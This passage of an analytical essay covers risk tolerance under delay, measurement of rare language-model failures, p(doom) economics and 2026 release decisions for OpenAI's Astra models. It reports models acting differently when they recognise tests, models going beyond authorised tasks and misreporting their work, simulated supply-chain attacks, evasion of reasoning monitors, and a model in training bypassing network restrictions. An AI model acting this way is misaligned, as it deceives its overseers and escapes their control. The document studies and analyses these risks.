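She may still have a good reason for her answer. If she thinks the company would probably find and repair the flaw within two years, the chance that it ever hurts anyone is lower than the probability she was asked about. A 63% chance of repair, together with the 5% discount rate, fully explains her answer. The researcher should therefore word both questions to rule out such explanations.

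| Innocent reason for a higher limit in two years | What to add to the questions |
|---|---|
| Someone could repair the flaw, or the product could go out of use | The probability already allows for this |
| Two years of sales bring more benefit than one day | The total benefit is the same in both cases |
| People could prepare, or treatments could improve | Equally many people suffer equally serious harm |
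| The company could save up for compensation | The money is already set aside |
| The respondent picked a round number | A list of probabilities in small steps |

If the ratio is still 3 after these changes, the engineer may be optimistic about distant risks, may find them hard to imagine, or may expect not to be blamed. A third question can help distinguish these explanations by describing a harm that happens tomorrow but that nobody discovers for two years. The chance of repair can no longer justify a higher limit, because the damage is already done, and late discovery often makes the harm worse because victims go untreated. Interest on compensation paid later could justify a little more risk, but not three times as much. Someone who still gives a much higher limit is responding to the delay in discovery, and the researcher can ask her whether she expects to be in the same job when the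 harm is discovered.

Checking a group for consistency takes many respondents, because people's limits can easily differ by a factor of ten or more. If the standard deviation is a factor of ten, two separate groups of about 70 people each are enough to detect a ratio of 3, but detecting a ratio of 1.10 would take about 8,700 people in each group. The check can therefore reveal a large departure from consistency, but it cannot show whether people discount at 5% or not at all. Asking everyone both questions, in random order, reduces the number of respondents needed, but some people may then try to look consistent.

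### What language models do with risk

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are starting to take part in such decisions. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) mentions a report that JPMorgan Chase plans to use AI for shareholder votes. A model's "risk tolerance" is a pattern in the choices it makes for other people, since the model does not wait for news or spend money itself. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* argues that the right approach to risk depends on whether an AI agent acts as a proxy for its user or works as an off-the-shelf tool.

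*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found that ChatGPT 4o and o1-mini chose more cautiously overall than the people whose lottery choices they were meant to reproduce. Asking in Chinese instead of English changed the models' answers. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) found that models, like people, often take more risk when they face losses, but that much of the variation depends on the scenario. A model's caution in one scenario may therefore be a poor guide to its caution in another.

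Models that reason step by step before answering can behave quite differently. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) studied a small model, Qwen3-4B, in detail. With reasoning switched on, it gambled almost exactly when the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure sum, and it weighted probabilities nearly as stated. But it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones. It almost never gambled when prompted to act afraid, and it accepted some gambles with a negative expected value when prompted to act angry. Such effects could confound a test of delay, because a harm "tomorrow" may sound more frightening than the same harm in two years.

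A cautious choice can also mean that a model overestimated the danger. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) separated perceived danger from willingness to take risks by recording a danger rating from 0 to 100 and an action on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. Six models and 100 people steered a simulated drone, judged how urgently patients needed care, and invested money. The table shows how consistent the models were, averaged over the three tasks. The first column of numbers is the typical spread of a model's danger ratings for identical situations, as a percentage of the average rating. The second is how often the model took its most common action when its danger ratings were similar.

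| Model | Spread of danger ratings | Most common action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 88.0% |
| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 20.2% | 96.3% |

Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to most aggressive in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues treat it as an exception, but one exception among six models is too many to assume that a new model's caution will carry over from one task to another. In the drone task, the models rated the danger only after finishing the run, so their own actions may have influenced the ratings.

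The consequences of a model's attitude to risk can depend on the other models in its environment, which a test of one model by itself would not show. In the competitive simulation in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), bolder models could gain when cautious ones withdrew. Raising the general level of risk usually made models more careful, but they adapted in different ways.

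### What language models do with delay

Models appear to be more patient than people. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, measured impatience using the standard formula, in which a reward D days away is worth 1/(1 + k × D) of its full value and a higher k means more impatience. They put k at about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for the models, so $100 in thirty days would be worth about $72 today to a typical person and at least $87 to a model. Reasoning made a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights less patient and one with 8 billion more patient.

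In their second test, they offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, and some prompts set a deadline of one to five years. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time, yet Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 picked the larger one about half the time. Its choices mostly depended on which option came first, so it would be misleading to read that average as indecision. Of the 29 other models they tested, only leading commercial ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, o3 and the Claude models, chose the sum that met the deadline in 95% to 100% of cases.

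Recent models do better on basic consistency. Fish and colleagues asked models to choose between money now and more money later, and scored both how consistently they chose and how well they handled a similar task with one clear goal. Most recent models scored well on both, and 36 versions of the prompt gave similar results. This is compatible with the large effects of context that Payne found, since rewording a question changes much less than moving it into a different scenario.

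The meaning of the answers is less clear. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a conversation about a choice between 20 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks. Asked to explain its answer, the model replied that it had no use for money and had imitated the way people discount the future. That explanation may not be accurate either, but it points to a real problem. A model may give the textbook answer to a familiar question from a psychology experiment, and that answer might not match what the model does when it manages someone's money.

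No published study seems to have given language models the same lottery with different resolution dates to test whether they accept more risk when the outcome becomes known later. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe models' risk and time preferences as entangled, and list risk among the dimensions future work should add.

### A protocol for crossing delay with risk

The test can use the same three conditions as an experiment with people: everything now, early news, and late news. Each prompt states a user's goals, and the model chooses for that user.

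1. Check competence. The model should compute expected values correctly, prefer a larger sure sum to a smaller one on the same date, and identify when each outcome becomes known. A model that fails has no measurable risk tolerance in this test.
2. Write at least twelve paraphrases of every question, in several settings, with some that do not resemble a classic experiment. Keep the emotional tone the same across dates, and mention an irrelevant later date in the everything-now condition, so that a reference to the future cannot cause the effect by itself.
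3. Present every pair of options in both orders and swap their labels. Report the share of pairs in which the choice changes with the order.
4. Start a new conversation for each question, repeat it several times, and record the exact model version, its settings and whether reasoning is switched on.
5. Give the model the same decisions as actions in a simulated task, and compare what it does with what it said it would do.

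Repeated answers from one AI model are not independent, so a large number of answers can make an estimate look more precise than it is. With three conditions, six lotteries and seven sure sums for each lottery, there are 126 choices. Presenting each choice in twelve paraphrases and two orders makes 3,024 prompts, and running each prompt five times produces 15,120 answers. Suppose late news raises the share of risky choices by six percentage points compared with early news. If the effect varies between paraphrases with a standard deviation of eight points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 points, rather than the roughly 4 to 8 we would get by treating every answer as an independent participant. More paraphrases would narrow the interval, while more repetitions would hardly help.

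For the simulated task, the researcher could put the model in charge of releasing a software update. It can release the update, pay for another test or cancel. The documents it reads give the probability of a flaw and state that the flaw would cause damage either the next day or two simulated years later, and that nobody could repair it in between. The model should rate the danger before it acts, so that the researcher can tell whether it misjudged the risk or tolerated it. The table shows an invented result.

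| | Damage the next day | Damage in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flaw probability the model calls acceptable | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Highest flaw probability at which it releases in most runs | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |

This model would seem unaffected by delay if it were tested only with a questionnaire, but when it acts, it accepts five times the risk if the damage comes later. If it rates the danger the same for both dates, misjudging the danger probably doesn't explain the difference. The researcher should then check whether the model overlooked the date or the statement about repairs, for example by asking it to list the relevant facts before it acts.

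The simulation has two weaknesses that better prompts cannot fully remove. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would in real use. The two simulated years also pass in seconds, so the test measures how a model responds to a description of delay. This is less of a problem than with people, because a model advising on a real release also knows about the delay only from a description.

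## Deciding whether to release an AI system whose rare failures appear only in use

Before releasing an AI system, a developer can run it many times and count the failures. Suppose it completes 10,000 trials that resemble real use without failing. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. That is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because at any higher rate the trials would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials, which statisticians call the rule of three.

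A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would still mean 30,000 failures over 100 million uses. The true rate may be much lower, but the trials can't show that. If the rate were 1 in 100,000, the developer would see a clean result about 90% of the time, and 100 million uses would then produce about 1,000 failures. To lower the bound to 1 in 100 million, the developer would need about 300 million clean trials, three times the number of uses it wanted to predict.

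The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and that someone recognises every failure. Suppose the 10,000 trials consist of 100 prompts run 100 times each, and each prompt either always fails or never does. The developer then has only 100 independent trials, and up to 3% of prompts could fail every time. Even if all 10,000 trials are independent, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000 if the people or programs checking the answers notice only half of the failures.

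Developers publish results of this kind. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions the system card (the document with a model's test results) for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The card gives a rate of 0.0% and reports no attempt by the model to get around an automatic review. The paper also mentions a study that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of another model, which, by the rule of three, is compatible with a misgrading rate of up to about 1 in 900.

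Most failures are not catastrophes, but a release involves so many uses that even a tiny share of catastrophic failures can exceed the risk limit. Suppose a company accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance that a release causes a catastrophe, the same limit as for an immediate loss in the earlier example. Over 100 million uses, the chance of catastrophe per use then has to stay below about 1 in 100 billion. If the company knows only that fewer than 3 uses in 10,000 fail, it also has to show that fewer than 1 failure in 30 million is catastrophic.

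### Estimating failures too rare to count

One early idea was to calculate the probability of failure from the network itself instead of running trials. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example in which a failure requires 20 internal features to be active at once, each of which is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to measure by sampling. But if a single cause can activate all 20 features, the true probability could be close to 1%. The researchers tried to carry such calculations through a network layer by layer, but reported that they had not yet done better than importance sampling.

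In importance sampling, researchers alter the model so that it fails often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the real model gives a certain bad answer with probability 1 in 10,000, and the altered one gives it with probability 1 in 10. Each time the altered model gives that answer, researchers count it as a thousandth of a failure. If it appears 100 times in 1,000 samples, the estimate for the real model is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of answers to measure this rate even roughly.

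Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered models by shifting their internal activations toward harmful answers. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling. They also gave 313 harmful requests to five models that developers had trained to refuse, used another model to judge the answers, and showed how much risk a tester can miss by checking only a single answer.

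| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 look about equally safe in the first column but not in the second. Some of the difference may come from the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 10,000 would find a "harmful" answer to 63% of requests even if the model never gave one. The result for Olmo suggests that this judge errs less often than that, but measuring very rare failures requires a judge whose errors are rarer than the failures.

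Reichherzer and his coauthors make failures common in a different way. Developers often reduce a bad behaviour by fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples of good behaviour. The researchers measure how fine-tuning changed the probability of each next piece of text, then reverse that change and push further in the same direction until failures become frequent. In their main example, they fine-tuned a model to write code that compares two secret codes without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures, and measuring the failure rates before and after fine-tuning took a few hundred thousand runs. In one illustration of their method, 124 of 1,024 runs of the altered model failed.

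They then extrapolate back to the fine-tuned model, which is 5.5 steps away, each the size of the original change. If each step back reduced the failure rate sixfold, the fine-tuned model would fail about 6 times in a million. If each step reduced it only fivefold, the model would fail about 17 times in a million, so a small error in the slope changes the estimate a lot. Even so, 37 of the 41 estimates in their tests were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, and the method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

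In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of even rarer events in small models, down to 1 in a billion, by training an altered copy of each model to produce them. They used models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights, and chose events whose true probability they could check. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, the average 95th-percentile error for events rarer than 1 in 10 million was 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. This is impressive, but still far from estimating the probability that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe.

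The main danger in importance sampling is that the altered model may fail in different ways from the real one. If the altered model almost never produces an important kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the sample will show it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid using an altered model by repeatedly moving their sampling effort to the unfinished answers that look most likely to end in failure, but their method depends on recognising those answers early.

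Estimates that are too low are more dangerous for a release decision than ones that are too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes scoring estimation methods in a way that can penalise underestimates more heavily.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

These methods mostly estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt. A developer also needs to know how the model will behave when millions of people write prompts that nobody tested. To predict this, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They then used the ten highest values to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

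The method relies on the tendency of −ln(−ln p) to rise in a straight line with ln n, where p is the probability that the worst of n prompts elicits a failure. Suppose this probability is 1 in 10⁶ for the worst of 100 prompts and 1 in 10⁴ for the worst of 1,000. The exponent has fallen by a third. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the probability will be about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A test with 1,000 prompts could therefore show no failures even though the model would regularly fail on a few prompts in wider use.

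Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their main misuse settings, the share was 72%. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time in those settings, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. They never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many prompts as they had sampled, and their test prompts always came from the same source as the prompts whose risk they were predicting.

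### Why use may differ from testing

Real prompts differ from test prompts because people find new uses for a system and attackers change their approach when one fails. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a request without trying to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be of little use in predicting the probability for another.

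The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center worried about a system that hides harmful goals during testing and acts on them later. They hoped to detect such a system when it occasionally mistook a test for real use. A model without hidden harmful goals could still learn to recognise situations that look like tests and act cautiously in them.

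Developers already face this problem. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model recognised evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had shown. In December 2026, OpenAI published a post about measuring alignment, meaning whether models behave as intended. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports that the company combines fixed tests with monitoring of real work and AI agents that search for violations. The company acknowledges that such searches do not show how often a problem occurs in real use.

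AI systems sometimes behave better in use than in tests. RBC-Ukraine describes an OpenAI finding that models especially inclined to consider how they were being evaluated obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. Developers still have to measure the difference, because they can't tell from a test result alone whether a system will behave better or worse in use.

Multiplying a failure rate by the number of uses gives only an average. Suppose a system is used 100 million times and each use has an independent 1 in 100 million chance of failure. The developer should expect one failure and would be very unlikely to see more than five. A second system, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that some event makes 10,000 copies fail together, also averages one failure. If that event happened, it would be a disaster, and the system would almost certainly have had no failures before it.

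### How much extinction risk an economic model tolerates

Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not settle how much of it to accept. The economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares the benefits of faster economic growth with the risk that AI causes human extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, extend this approach to several kinds of AI takeover. "P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability of such a catastrophe.

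Their model has a benevolent planner who chooses for humanity. Without transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, consumption grows by 30% a year in their baseline, but there is a probability p that everyone dies immediately. The planner values consumption C by

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

where θ is relative risk aversion, and she gives death a utility of zero. If W₀ is the discounted total of utility without the AI and W₁ is the total with a safe AI, she is indifferent when (1 − p) × W₁ = W₀. The highest risk she accepts is therefore

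p* = 1 − W₀ / W₁.

At a discount rate of 3% a year and a risk aversion of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner find that p* is 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the detailed results and the discussion both give 0.28%.) With a risk aversion of 1, p* is about 45%, and with 2 it is 0.00115%. With a risk aversion of 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

These differences arise because utility has a ceiling when risk aversion is above 1. At a risk aversion of 1.5, for example, utility can never exceed 2, however rich people become. If people are already close to the ceiling, faster growth can add very little utility, so the planner will not risk much for it.

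How close people are to the highest possible utility depends on the level of consumption at which life is worth no more than death. The published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. This is a strange assumption, because someone who consumed one ten-thousandth of today's average would already have more than half of the highest possible utility. The last column below repeats the calculation with a multiple of 100 instead of 47,000.

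| Relative risk aversion | Tolerable risk in the paper | Tolerable risk with a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.00115% | 0.54% |

The baseline result changes by a factor of 22, so 0.28% should not be treated as a measured safety standard. The qualitative result is more robust. If extra consumption eventually adds almost nothing to well-being, even very rapid growth cannot justify a large chance of extinction.

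In this model, the planner tolerates more risk when extinction would come later. She accepts certain extinction if it comes no earlier than 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 3% a year, that loss counts about as much as a 0.28% chance of the same loss today, which is her limit for immediate extinction. She also accepts a 1.2% chance of extinction in 50 years, roughly 4.5 times that limit. The extra tolerance comes entirely from discounting, so anyone who refuses to discount future deaths should reject it.

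Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient planner would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction because she cares more about future riches. Their results support this when risk aversion is 1, but not at their baseline of 1.5, where the tolerable risk falls from 0.28% to 0.08% as the discount rate falls from 3% to 0.2%. This is probably because the world without AI also approaches the utility ceiling eventually, and a patient planner doesn't mind waiting.

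The model also leaves out some benefits. Jones considered the possibility that AI reduces mortality. The planner would then weigh the deaths AI might cause against the deaths it might prevent, rather than against consumption. This makes taking the risk more attractive, though Growiec and Prettner point out that AI could also help someone create a lethal pathogen.

A more serious omission is the option to wait, since the planner must either develop the AI now or never develop it. If she could wait while researchers made it safer, she might refuse a risk below p*, for the same reason that a company may wait for a useful test before releasing a product. Accepting a risk is also no reason to stop reducing it. With a risk aversion of 1, the planner who would tolerate a 45% risk would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk.

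### Whether to write down a number

A numerical limit allows companies to divide an overall risk between them, which words such as "low" do not. If a society accepted a total risk of 0.28% and expected 50 equally risky releases, each release could carry a risk of about 0.0056%, or 1 in 18,000. Without such a limit, each developer could call its own risk small while the total kept growing. Other industries already use numerical limits. Aviation regulators, for example, expect catastrophic failures of a large aircraft's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

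The best objection to a numerical limit is that nobody can measure the risk. Aircraft engineers know a lot about how parts fail and have millions of flights to learn from. AI developers have no record of extinction-level failures, and the most important ways to fail may be ones nobody has thought of. A company under pressure to release could choose assumptions that put its estimate below the limit. It could also treat the limit as permission to take risks it could easily avoid.

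A numerical risk estimate seems most useful when the failure, such as writing insecure code or acting without permission, is well defined and testers can measure how often it happens. For an AI takeover, an estimate is mostly someone's judgment. It is still worth writing down so that colleagues can challenge it, but a company should not rely on it alone. A threshold based on what the system can do is easier to check.

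### What developers' policies and the EU code require

Developers' own policies mostly use such capability thresholds. The 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before release, a model at the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of such harm. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The framework does not specify what probability of severe harm is low enough.

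Companies can sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, signatories must define risk tiers in advance, explain when a risk is acceptable and allow a safety margin. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can do so in words instead of numbers, and they choose the acceptance criteria themselves. The code therefore makes each company's risk limit easier to inspect but doesn't set a common limit.

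A developer's limit on risk can depend on its competitors. Semafor's report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* says that in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

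A reasonable argument for such exceptions is that total risk may rise if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its customers. But the argument holds only if the careful developer's release displaces the careless one's. If both systems are used, the second release may add risk. And if every company makes the same exception, the least cautious competitor effectively sets the limit for all of them.

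### The Astra decisions

OpenAI's decisions about its Astra models in 2026 show how a company applies these rules under pressure. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A few weeks earlier, OpenAI agents under evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both that incident and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk.

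On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, and the company restricted access to the most powerful cyber tools.

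Later that month, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back. It also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, such as failing to disclose accurately what it had done.

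GPT-6 Astra had behavioural problems as well as dangerous capabilities, so OpenAI does not seem to have simply accepted one model's dangerous capabilities and rejected another's bad behaviour. That distinction would be defensible, because restrictions on access can contain a dangerous capability more easily than a tendency to ignore restrictions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, this happened in 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

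A failure that occurs in 29% of runs is not rare, and the failures that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra apparently weren't rare either. OpenAI's testers could see them before release. The decision therefore shows that a company will sometimes give up a planned launch when tests go badly, but not what it would do about a failure too rare to appear in tests.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to thezvi, the system card reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether the problems of GPT-6.1 had gone away.

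None of these decisions shows that people accept more risk when harm is further away. The models and the evidence about them differed. Between the September release and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1, a model in training bypassed OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the internet, and industry leaders publicly called for slower development. Competition and financial incentives had changed again by November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the new release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut and while OpenAI was raising money.

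### Fixing the limit before the release date

Before anyone announces a launch, a company should decide what evidence it needs to release the system. Once it has promised customers or investors a date, each extra day of testing is a visible delay, while the harm that testing might prevent remains hypothetical. Setting the requirement early also protects the decision from changes in people's willingness to take risks as the date approaches.

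The limit should specify a test as well as a probability. For a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000, the company could require 300,000 representative trials without a failure. A system with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass about 5% of the time. But a system with a true rate of 1 in a million, ten times better than required, would still fail the test 26% of the time, and the company would then lose time on further testing or repairs it didn't need.

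Repeated attempts weaken the test. If a company makes ten versions of a system, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and tests them separately, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The safeguard is failing if the company keeps retesting until it gets a clean result, or if every change it makes to the limit after seeing the results loosens it. New evidence can justify a looser limit, but people who don't benefit from the launch should approve the change.

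### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group of users and expands only if nothing goes wrong. By the rule of three, if a stage has no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate implies at most about 30 expected failures in a next stage ten times as large, or six in one twice as large. Smaller steps therefore limit the damage from unexpected failures, but they also make many people wait longer for something useful.

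Staged release works much less well when harm takes time to appear. If a failure becomes visible only after two years, a first month without failures is almost no evidence of safety. The developer would have to wait two years between stages, which few companies would do, or look for earlier signs of trouble, such as attempts to get around a restriction. Staging also can't help much if a single event would make all copies fail together, and it can't undo the publication of a model's weights.

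The developer can also give access to particular capabilities in stages, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber tools, but this can disrupt honest users' work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could mistake legitimate work for misuse, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action, while a task run through OpenAI's programming interface would stop.

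The same safeguard includes being able to stop a model quickly. When the model in training reached the internet in September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. This doesn't shorten the time someone takes to notice the problem and decide to give the instruction.

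A staged release no longer works as a safeguard if the next stage begins on a fixed date regardless of the monitoring results. It is also a warning sign if nobody at the company can name a result that would have stopped the expansion.

### Letting outsiders test the system

Outside evaluators can question assumptions that the developer's staff no longer notice, and they have less to gain from a launch. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The announcement also covers disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, where such arrangements are most likely to fail.

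How much outside evaluators can find depends on their access to the model. Reichherzer and colleagues' method, for example, requires the model from before and after fine-tuning, along with the full set of probabilities for each next piece of text. An evaluator who can only type questions into the finished product can't use it. Giving outsiders this access takes the developer time and creates a risk that the model will leak.

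Several evaluators are better than one only if they make different mistakes. If two evaluators each miss 30% of serious flaws and work independently, about 9% will get past both. If they run the same tests, the figure stays near 30%.

The easiest way to see whether outside evaluation matters is to look for a decision it changed. If a company repeatedly gives evaluators access only a few days before launch, or publishes only favourable reports, it is probably using the evaluations for reassurance. Evaluators who depend on one developer for most of their income may soften their conclusions without being asked.

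### Reviewing the decision as if the outcome were due tomorrow

Before approving a release, reviewers can apply the two-question check. They imagine that they will learn tomorrow whether the release causes a catastrophe and will have to explain their choice to the people affected, with everything else unchanged. If they would refuse the release under these conditions, they need to explain why it becomes acceptable when the outcome comes later.

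A good chance of repairing the flaw in time can be such an explanation, but the reviewers should estimate that chance as a number, because "we will probably have fixed it by then" is too vague.

Before a release, reviewers can imagine that the system causes a disaster tomorrow. This exercise takes perhaps an hour, but it could make them too cautious, because frightened people may reject a release that would prevent more harm than it causes. They should therefore also imagine that the benefits arrive tomorrow, including any lives the system would save.

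No experiment has yet shown that such a review improves decisions. Cappelen and colleagues found almost no difference when people choosing for strangers learned the outcome three months later, so the review may often change nothing, but it takes little enough effort to be worth trying. The review has become a formality if reviewers always give the same limit for both dates without discussing their reasons, or if they drop every objection once someone mentions the launch schedule.
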